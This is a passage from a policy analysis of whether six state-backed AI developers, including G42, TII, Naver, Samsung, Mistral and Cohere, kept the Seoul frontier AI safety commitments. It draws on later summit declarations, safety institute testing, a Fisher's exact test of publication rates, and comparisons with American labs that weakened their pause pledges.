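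Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the statement, but Britain and the United States did not. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British government objected that the text was unclear on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The government did not list companies' failure to meet the deadline among its stated objections.

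As host, France had the best opportunity to ask Mistral for its framework. There is no public sign that it did. French officials may have asked privately, but Mistral has still not published a framework.

### Who keeps the list

No government appears to publish a list of which signatories have kept the pledge. The UK government's official page would be the natural place for one, but its change log shows no updates since the last signatories were added. The UK government was still recruiting companies three days before the frameworks were due.

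A government could, with little work, compile a list of each company's name, a link to its framework and the date of the latest version. METR already records this information without any official powers. A government might hesitate to judge whether Cohere's framework is good enough, but it could report that Mistral's and TII's are missing without making such a judgment.

One explanation for the reluctance is diplomatic. A government that wants Chinese and Gulf companies to join a voluntary pledge has a reason not to embarrass them afterwards, since they could leave or refuse to sign the next one. But embarrassment is the only penalty for breaking the Seoul commitments, so a government that spares the companies has no other way to enforce the commitments.

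### What the safety institutes have tested

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, but the institute's work still falls within the subject of the pledge. Singh and colleagues note that the national institutes now test models for security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, which are among the severe risks a framework should cover.

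The British institute's best-known tests are of American models, such as the simulated network attacks with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. This is a sensible use of limited staff, because those models are much stronger than any from the six state-backed developers. But it means the most experienced government testers have published little about those six.

Mistral is a partial exception. In 2025, institutes from several countries, including Britain and South Korea, tested Mistral Large and a Google model in ten languages. The tests covered areas such as privacy, crime and attempts to get round refusals. They helped identify languages in which safeguards are weaker, but did not measure whether either model could help someone build a weapon.

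South Korea opened its own AI safety institute in November 2024. At the end of 2025, the science ministry announced results from a safety evaluation of a model from Kakao, a Korean rival of Naver that never signed the Seoul commitments. The institute had carried out the evaluation with a national standards body. The evaluation shows that the institute can examine a domestic company's model and publish the outcome. No similar result for Naver's HyperCLOVA X or Samsung's Gauss appears to be public.

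The position is no clearer in the other home countries. Canada's stake in Cohere comes with a promise of continued work with the Canadian institute, but neither side seems to have published a test of a Cohere model for severe risks. The United Arab Emirates was not a founding member of the international network of institutes. Mistral let unnamed "state authorities" attack a version of Large 4 before it released the weights. This is the strongest evidence that any government has tested one of the six companies' current models for dangerous abilities, but the authorities have not published their findings.

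### New Delhi: a different set of promises

The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration was supported by 92 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, France and Canada. Singh and colleagues counted how often each summit's main declaration referred to AI safety and found that the Indian one never uses the word "safety", so it cannot have named the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, let alone reviewed them.

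| Meeting | References to "AI safety" | Treatment of the Seoul commitments | Which of the six signed a company pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | Announced alongside the declaration | All six |
| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | "Noted", without the deadline | Only governments signed the statement |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | Not named | Cohere; the names of two signatories are unconfirmed |
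| Paris, November 2026 | Not counted | Credited as groundwork | Cohere and Mistral |

Companies made two new promises in India, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first was to study how people use AI and publish anonymous, combined findings. India's technology ministry hoped these would inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second was to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures.

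Neither promise deals with severe risks, although Fortune (2026) called them "a pair of safety commitments". Better testing in more languages has some safety value, because a model may refuse a request in English and answer it in Hindi, but safety was not the main purpose.

Singh and colleagues count thirteen companies that signed. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven of them, and Cohere is the only one of the six on that list. The language promise suited Cohere, whose research arm launched models covering more than 70 languages at the same summit. G42 also used the summit to announce a supercomputer in India with the chip company Cerebras and other partners.

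The New Delhi commitments improve on Seoul in one respect, which is that companies' reports should be easier to find. Companies should publish their findings on AI use by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and The Asia Group expects them to report progress through an existing G7 scheme for AI developers.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Severe risks returned to the agenda on 9 November 2026, when President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. Their declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Seoul commitments among five earlier efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation, but does not report who kept the commitments.

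Mistral and Cohere signed the Paris call. The other four developers did not, and neither did South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. Sources are consistent on this, but their full lists of signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives six countries and ten companies. The call remained open to new signatures, so more may have joined.

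Some of the new promises go further than those made in Seoul. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. Developers must disclose known risks and be able to shut down models "within their control".

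That last phrase matters for Mistral, which had released the weights of Large 4 eleven days earlier and cannot shut down the downloaded copies. The developers acknowledge the danger of users stripping out a model's safeguards and say it is important to address this while keeping the benefits of open weights, but they do not say how.

The call is weaker in other ways. It has no deadline and does not require a company to publish a framework or state the point at which it would hold back a model. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Mistral could therefore sign a declaration that credits the Seoul commitments while its own Seoul framework was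 21 months overdue.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Separately, several large developers agreed in December 2026 to the Dumfries House Principles, ten general principles that followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* names none of the six.

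The United States has tried a more specific approach with its own leading laboratories. Under a pledge from September 2026, they should have internal safety teams and outside evaluation partners by 31 December, and independent committees to review compliance by the end of January 2027. LaCasse reports that the consequences of missing these dates are unknown. Even so, four tasks and two dates leave a company less room for delay than a single deadline that passed almost two years ago.

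### Broker, backer and regulator

A government can broker a pledge by persuading companies to sign it, back companies with money, contracts or publicity, or regulate them by making and enforcing rules. Most of the governments here do more than one of these.

| Government | As broker | As backer | As regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Co-hosted the Seoul summit | No major role with any of the six | None of the six has its headquarters there |
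| South Korea | Co-hosted the Seoul summit | Chips for Naver's group; tax credits for Samsung | Enforces the AI Basic Act |
| France | Hosted both Paris meetings | Public investment in Mistral | Mainly through the EU |
| Canada | Only a signatory | Equity commitment to Cohere | Promised oversight under the Paris Call |
| United Arab Emirates | Only a signatory | Owns TII; a state fund holds part of G42 | Would have to regulate its own laboratory |

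France's work as a broker conflicted with its support for Mistral in February 2025, when Macron recommended the company's chatbot on television the night before he hosted the summit. France has continued to combine the two roles. On 2 December 2026, about three weeks after the Paris Call, Macron published the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), on competitiveness, and announced a public-private initiative for European research on sovereign AI. His promotion of Mistral's chatbot leaves him badly placed to ask in public whether the company has kept its safety promise, though none of this proves that France protected Mistral from questions.

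South Korea asked for more when it brokered the pledge than it now requires by law. Lee wanted safety measures throughout a model's life, but the AI Basic Act's duties on the largest models probably do not apply to any model that Naver or Samsung is known to have built. Naver cited the Act in rewriting its framework, and the new version leaves out the promise to withhold dangerous models. The science ministry does not appear to have objected, and it later chose Naver's group for the cybersecurity model.

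Canada's conflict of interest is the newest. It signed the Paris Call alongside Cohere eleven days after committing to invest in the company. The call gives national authorities oversight of developers' compliance with safety standards, so Canada has promised to supervise a company in which it is buying a stake. If its institute found a new Cohere model too dangerous to release, the government would lose money by acting on the finding. Canada could reduce this conflict by asking another country's institute to test the model and publish the non-sensitive results, which the Paris Call already encourages.

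## Does state backing explain who followed through?

State backing explains little of the difference between the six developers. The UAE government's own laboratory published no framework, while G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, published the most detailed of the six. The developers with looser ties to their governments also differed in whether they published one. Across all twenty signatories, how close a developer's models are to the leading ones is a better predictor of whether it published, but this pattern does not hold among these six.

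### The six cases side by side

| Developer | State backing | Framework published | Severe risks covered | Evidence of use | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Part-owned by a state fund; government contracts | 6 February 2025 | Biological weapons and cyberattacks, each with a threshold | A governance board and a testing leaderboard, but no result for a named model | None known |
| TII | Owned by the Abu Dhabi government | No | None | Refusal tests only | Nothing to revise |
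| Naver | Public pension fund holds about 9%; state chips since September 2026 | 17 June 2024 | Loss of control and biochemical misuse, without a threshold | No results from the promised evaluations | Version 2.0 of July 2026 omits both |
| Samsung | Public pension fund holds about 7%; tax credits | Only an undated document on device AI | None | No results for severe risks | None known |
| Mistral | State bank investment, contracts and presidential promotion | No | None in public | Outside attacks on Large 4, without a published threshold | Nothing to revise |
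| Cohere | Federal investment and computing funds; direct stake agreed in October 2026 | 11 February 2025 | Malware, without a threshold | No comparison of a named model with a limit | None; still version 1.0 |

None of the six developers has published a result from testing one of its models against its own thresholds, so there is no difference at that step for state backing to explain. They differ mainly in whether they published a framework at all and in how much it covers.

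### Three in six against nine in eleven

Stelling and colleagues counted published frameworks from nine of the eleven American signatories, three of the six state-backed developers and none of the three Chinese companies. Their count excludes Samsung's device document and IBM's summary of its governance practices. TII and Mistral are not known to have published a framework since, so the count for the state-backed developers is still three of six in December 2026.

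Three of the six state-backed companies published, compared with nine of the 11 American companies. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, measures how likely a gap at least this large would be if state backing made no difference. There are 12,376 ways to pick six of the 17 companies, and the test counts how many of the 12 publishers each pick would contain.

| Publishers among the six | Number of ways | Share |
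|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 330 | 2.7% |
| **3 (the actual result)** | **2,200** | **17.8%** |
| 4 | 4,950 | 40.0% |
| 5 | 3,960 | 32.0% |
| 6 | 924 | 7.5% |

The figure for three publishers comes from choosing three of the 12 companies that published (220 ways) and three of the five that did not (10 ways). The two-sided p-value adds up every outcome that is no more likely than the actual one:

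(12 + 330 + 2,200 + 924) / 12,376 ≈ 0.28

Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least this unusual more than a quarter of the time. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 before treating a difference as established.

State backing could still have an effect. With nine of eleven American developers publishing, the test could have detected a difference only if at least five of the six state-backed developers had published nothing. If two of the six had published, the p-value would have been 0.11.

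The result also changes a great deal with small changes to the count.

| Version of the count | State-backed | Comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 3 of 6 | 9 of 11 | 0.28 |
| Samsung's and IBM's documents count | 4 of 6 | 10 of 11 | 0.51 |
| IBM and Inflection AI have published since | 3 of 6 | 11 of 11 | 0.03 |
| Without the five leading American developers | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |

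The third row is hypothetical, but nobody seems to have rechecked IBM or Inflection since METR's December 2025 comparison. One document on each company's website would be enough to make an unremarkable gap "significant".

The last row is more informative. Stelling and colleagues regard Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the leaders in model capabilities, and all five published. Without them, the gap between American and state-backed signatories shrinks to one company.

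The American developers are also an imperfect comparison group, because some have or want government contracts, which count as state backing here. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026 and began seeking defence partnerships. The count therefore compares companies more by where they are based than by how much government support they get.

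A yes-or-no count also treats G42's framework and Cohere's as equal, although one has thresholds for two severe risks and the other has none.

Six cases are also too few to choose between explanations. There are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, so an irrelevant trait shared by three of them has a one-in-twenty chance of matching the three publishers exactly. Testing five such traits gives about a 23% chance of at least one perfect match. An explanation that fits all six cases would still need other support, such as a document or a witness.

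### Two pairs from the same countries

Nationality alone does not determine whether a developer followed through. G42 and TII have the same home government and signed the commitments on the same day, but only G42 published a safety framework. Naver and Samsung also share a home government, but only Naver wrote a framework that dealt with severe risks.

The pairs also give conflicting evidence about the effect of close ties to the state. In the Emirates, the developer with the closer tie published nothing, while in South Korea, Naver had somewhat closer ties than Samsung and published eight months early. If state backing had a strong and consistent effect, both pairs should show the same pattern.

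Country could still matter in combination with something else. None of the three Chinese signatories published, and adding them to the six means that three of nine non-American companies published, compared with nine of eleven American ones (p = 0.06). This result is closer to the usual cut-off for statistical significance than the main result, but it tests whether American companies differ from all others. Mistral and Cohere can't be compared with other signatories from their own countries because there are none.

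### State ownership

TII, which answers only to the state, is the best case for the idea that ownership discourages publication.

G42 is the strongest counterexample to the idea that state backing makes developers less likely to follow through, since it is partly state-owned and still met the deadline. Samsung also counts against the idea, because the state has little control over the company and it still published no framework for severe risks.

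Full ownership may work differently from part ownership. TII is the only one of the six that a government owns outright, so there is no second case to test this on.

### Foreign suppliers and customers

Foreign companies and governments had a reason to care how G42 and Naver behaved. G42 needed American chips and had signed an assurance agreement with Microsoft that covered responsible AI. Naver wanted to build national models for foreign governments and presented its first safety framework as part of that offer.

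Mistral is the main counterexample. It has foreign investors, suppliers and customers, but none of them led it to publish a framework. Its customers' priorities may explain why. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Open weights address that worry directly, and a promise to withhold dangerous models would do nothing to ease it.

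A developer's dependence on a foreign party therefore seems to matter only when that party asks for safety assurances and can withhold something the developer values. This explanation fits G42 well, but it rests largely on that one company, whose motives are uncertain.

Outside help may have mattered as much as outside pressure. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which could explain its level of detail, whatever led G42 to want one.

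### Domestic law

Law is a good explanation for what companies write in their safety frameworks. When Naver rewrote its framework, it took definitions from the AI Basic Act and dropped procedures that the Act did not require for Naver's models.

Chinese developers similarly had many safety obligations at home, but none required the document promised in Seoul. In China, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. These rules mostly concern content and ordinary security, and do not require a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risks. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies also signed a domestic safety pledge under a state-backed industry alliance.

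Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Stelling and colleagues note that the Californian law took effect on 1 January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework.

These laws came too late to be the main reason for the American lead. METR had counted all nine American frameworks by December 2025, and most had appeared by the Paris summit that February. From 2026, however, a leading American developer that deleted its framework could be breaking the law, while G42 or Cohere could probably delete theirs without legal penalty at home. Future comparisons will have to allow for this difference.

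Mistral is again the hardest case. It probably faces the strictest law of the six, but the EU's Code lets it send a framework to the regulator without publishing it, so strict law doesn't guarantee public follow-through.

### Protection from regulation

A government could also make its national champion less likely to keep the commitments by shielding it from rules. Companies sometimes adopt voluntary standards to show that binding ones are unnecessary, and a company that trusts its government to block binding rules has less need to do so. France fits this explanation, since it campaigned against binding duties for general-purpose models in 2023 and stayed silent about Mistral's missing framework in 2025.

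But state backing did not protect Mistral very well from regulation. The final AI Act kept binding safety duties for the most powerful models, and Mistral still published no safety framework. Cohere and G42 both published one, though no law at home required it. Low regulatory pressure therefore does not by itself explain Mistral's failure to publish.

There is also no evidence that Mistral expected France to protect it from questions about the Seoul commitments. A letter or meeting note showing that it did would considerably strengthen this explanation.

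### Type of business

The companies' products explain much of what their frameworks cover. Cohere, which sells to businesses, rated the risks that worry its customers. Samsung, which makes devices, wrote about AI on devices. Naver focused on consumer services as it added AI to its search engine and shops.

Business type is much worse at explaining whether a framework exists. TII and Mistral, the two developers without any document, release many of their models with open weights, and a promise to withhold models is awkward for a company that gives them away. But Meta, which also built much of its AI reputation on open weights, published a framework, as did the hardware maker NVIDIA.

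### How far the six are behind the leaders

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranked 83 entries at the end of October 2026, some of which were the same model at different settings. Its index combines nine tests, including tests of office work, coding, physics and factual reliability.

| Developer | Model | Score | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (for comparison) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | – |
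| Mistral | Large 4 | 26 | 33 points |
| Cohere | Command A+ | 6 | 53 points |
| Naver | HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B) | No current score | Unknown |
| TII | Falcon-H1R-7B | No current score | Unknown |
| G42 | None under its own name | – | Unknown |
| Samsung | None | – | Unknown |

The gap has not closed since. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first by mid-November in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, and Large 4 still scored 26 late that month in Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*.

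Mistral calls Large 4 the best open model built in the West. It did place first among Western open models in the October ranking, but only one point ahead of Meta's Muse Spark Open. The top open model overall, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32.

The other four are harder to place. The leaderboard lists K2 Think V2 without a current score; the name suggests a successor to the model G42 launched with an Abu Dhabi university. Another G42 model, Llama-Sherkala, is based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, according to the European Open Source AI Index. A company is unlikely to reach the frontier by adapting a small model from 2024. But small size alone is weaker evidence of low capability than it used to be. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 20 on the leaderboard, only six points below Large 4, which has about 37 times as many parameters.

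Epoch AI's index shows how Mistral's position has changed over time. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the index since September 2024.

| Date | Mistral model | Score | Best model at the time | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | 121.2 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 6.4 |
| July 2024 | Large 2 | 127.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 2.5 |
| November 2024 | Large 2, updated | 128.8 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 7.9 |
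| May 2025 | Medium 3 | 135.3 | o3 | 147.1 | 11.7 |
| April 2026 | Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 19.2 |

At 14 points a year, a gap of 19.2 points is about 16 months. The release dates also put the gap at about 16 months, since OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7 in December 2024. The last row may overstate the gap somewhat because Medium 3.5 was not Mistral's largest model. Large 4 came out later.

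In July 2024, two months after signing the pledge, Mistral was very close to the frontier. Epoch's margin of error for Mistral's Large 2 model overlaps with its margin for GPT-4o, the best model when the companies signed. The argument that Mistral was behind the frontier is therefore weakest for the months when it should have been writing its framework.

### Does the pledge bind a developer behind the frontier?

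In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, references to models and systems "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only". A company behind the leaders can therefore argue that it has no model that it must assess or hold back. It could add that it has nothing to put in a framework meant to show how it develops frontier models responsibly.

Mistral and Cohere are clearly behind the frontier on the October index, and the other four almost certainly are too, so the argument about assessing and holding back is sound. Naver's missing evaluations, for example, violate its own framework more clearly than they violate the pledge.

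Mistral's work on cybersecurity may be an exception, because the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index do not directly measure the ability to break into a network. But the pledge's definition of a frontier model covers general-purpose models as a whole, so strength in one field would probably not qualify Large 4.

The argument is wrong about the framework. The signatories promised to publish one by a fixed date, however capable their models were, and agreed in paragraph II to monitor how close a model is to a threshold. A developer can monitor this only if it sets the threshold before its model reaches it.

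Similarly, the EU's Code asks developers to define at least one risk level for abilities that no current model has, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains. The Code does not govern the Seoul commitments, but it shows that regulators consider it normal to write rules for models that do not exist yet.

The signatories' behaviour also counts against the excuse that the pledge does not apply to developers that don't lead the field. Cohere, G42 and Naver did not lead it, but each published a framework. The three that did not publish one are not known to have said publicly that the pledge does not apply to them.

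A more serious problem with a relative definition is that it compares a model with its rivals, while the danger depends on what the model can do. On Epoch's index, Mistral's Medium 3.5 scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4 (143.0), which Anthropic released under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because of the risk of biological weapons. Mistral's model may be much weaker in biology, since a similar general score does not mean similar ability there. But a company that stayed 16 months behind the leaders could pass every level of ability that once worried them without its models ever counting as frontier models.

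The delay is a reasonable argument for lighter testing. By the time a follower reaches a given capability level, the leaders' customers have used similar models for a year or more, and everyone has had time to see whether the feared harm occurred. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because the leaders' early experience comes mostly from services they could monitor and switch off.

Across all signatories, distance from the frontier explains well who published a framework. All five leading developers did, compared with seven of the other fifteen (p-value of about 0.055). The leaders faced more scrutiny and had models that made a framework useful. Within the six, however, the pattern reverses. Mistral has the highest score but no public framework, while Cohere published one and scores 6.

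### American developers weakened their promises too

Private American developers also weakened their promises, so state backing alone does not explain why companies retreated. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute wrote that the weakened pause pledges of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The table sets changes that Stelling and colleagues found at three of the leading companies beside Naver's rewrite.

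| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would pause on its own if its safeguards fell short | No unilateral pause since February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Two cyber thresholds with numbers; three named councils oversee safety | One general cyber definition; an "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI | Outside teams would test its safeguards; it would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may" show outside teams unredacted documents; it "may" notify law enforcement |
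| Naver | Would withhold risky models | Assesses the impact of high-risk services, with no rule for withholding them |

Google DeepMind also allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. If several companies do this, each one that lowers its standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

Anthropic has kept revising its policy since it dropped its pause commitment. Five of the nine versions in METR's *Published company policies* date from February 2026 or later. Frequent revision makes a policy harder for outsiders to track.

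Competition explains these retreats better than government support does. A company that promises to pause alone risks falling behind rivals that keep going. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three made their support conditional on competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

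The five American companies with documented retreats, counting xAI, are also the five leaders. This is partly because the institute does not grade Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA or Magic. But promises to hold back are also hardest for the leading companies to keep, because they are the most likely to have a model that triggers them. G42 and Cohere have not weakened their frameworks, but neither is known to have built a model that would have made its promises hard to keep.
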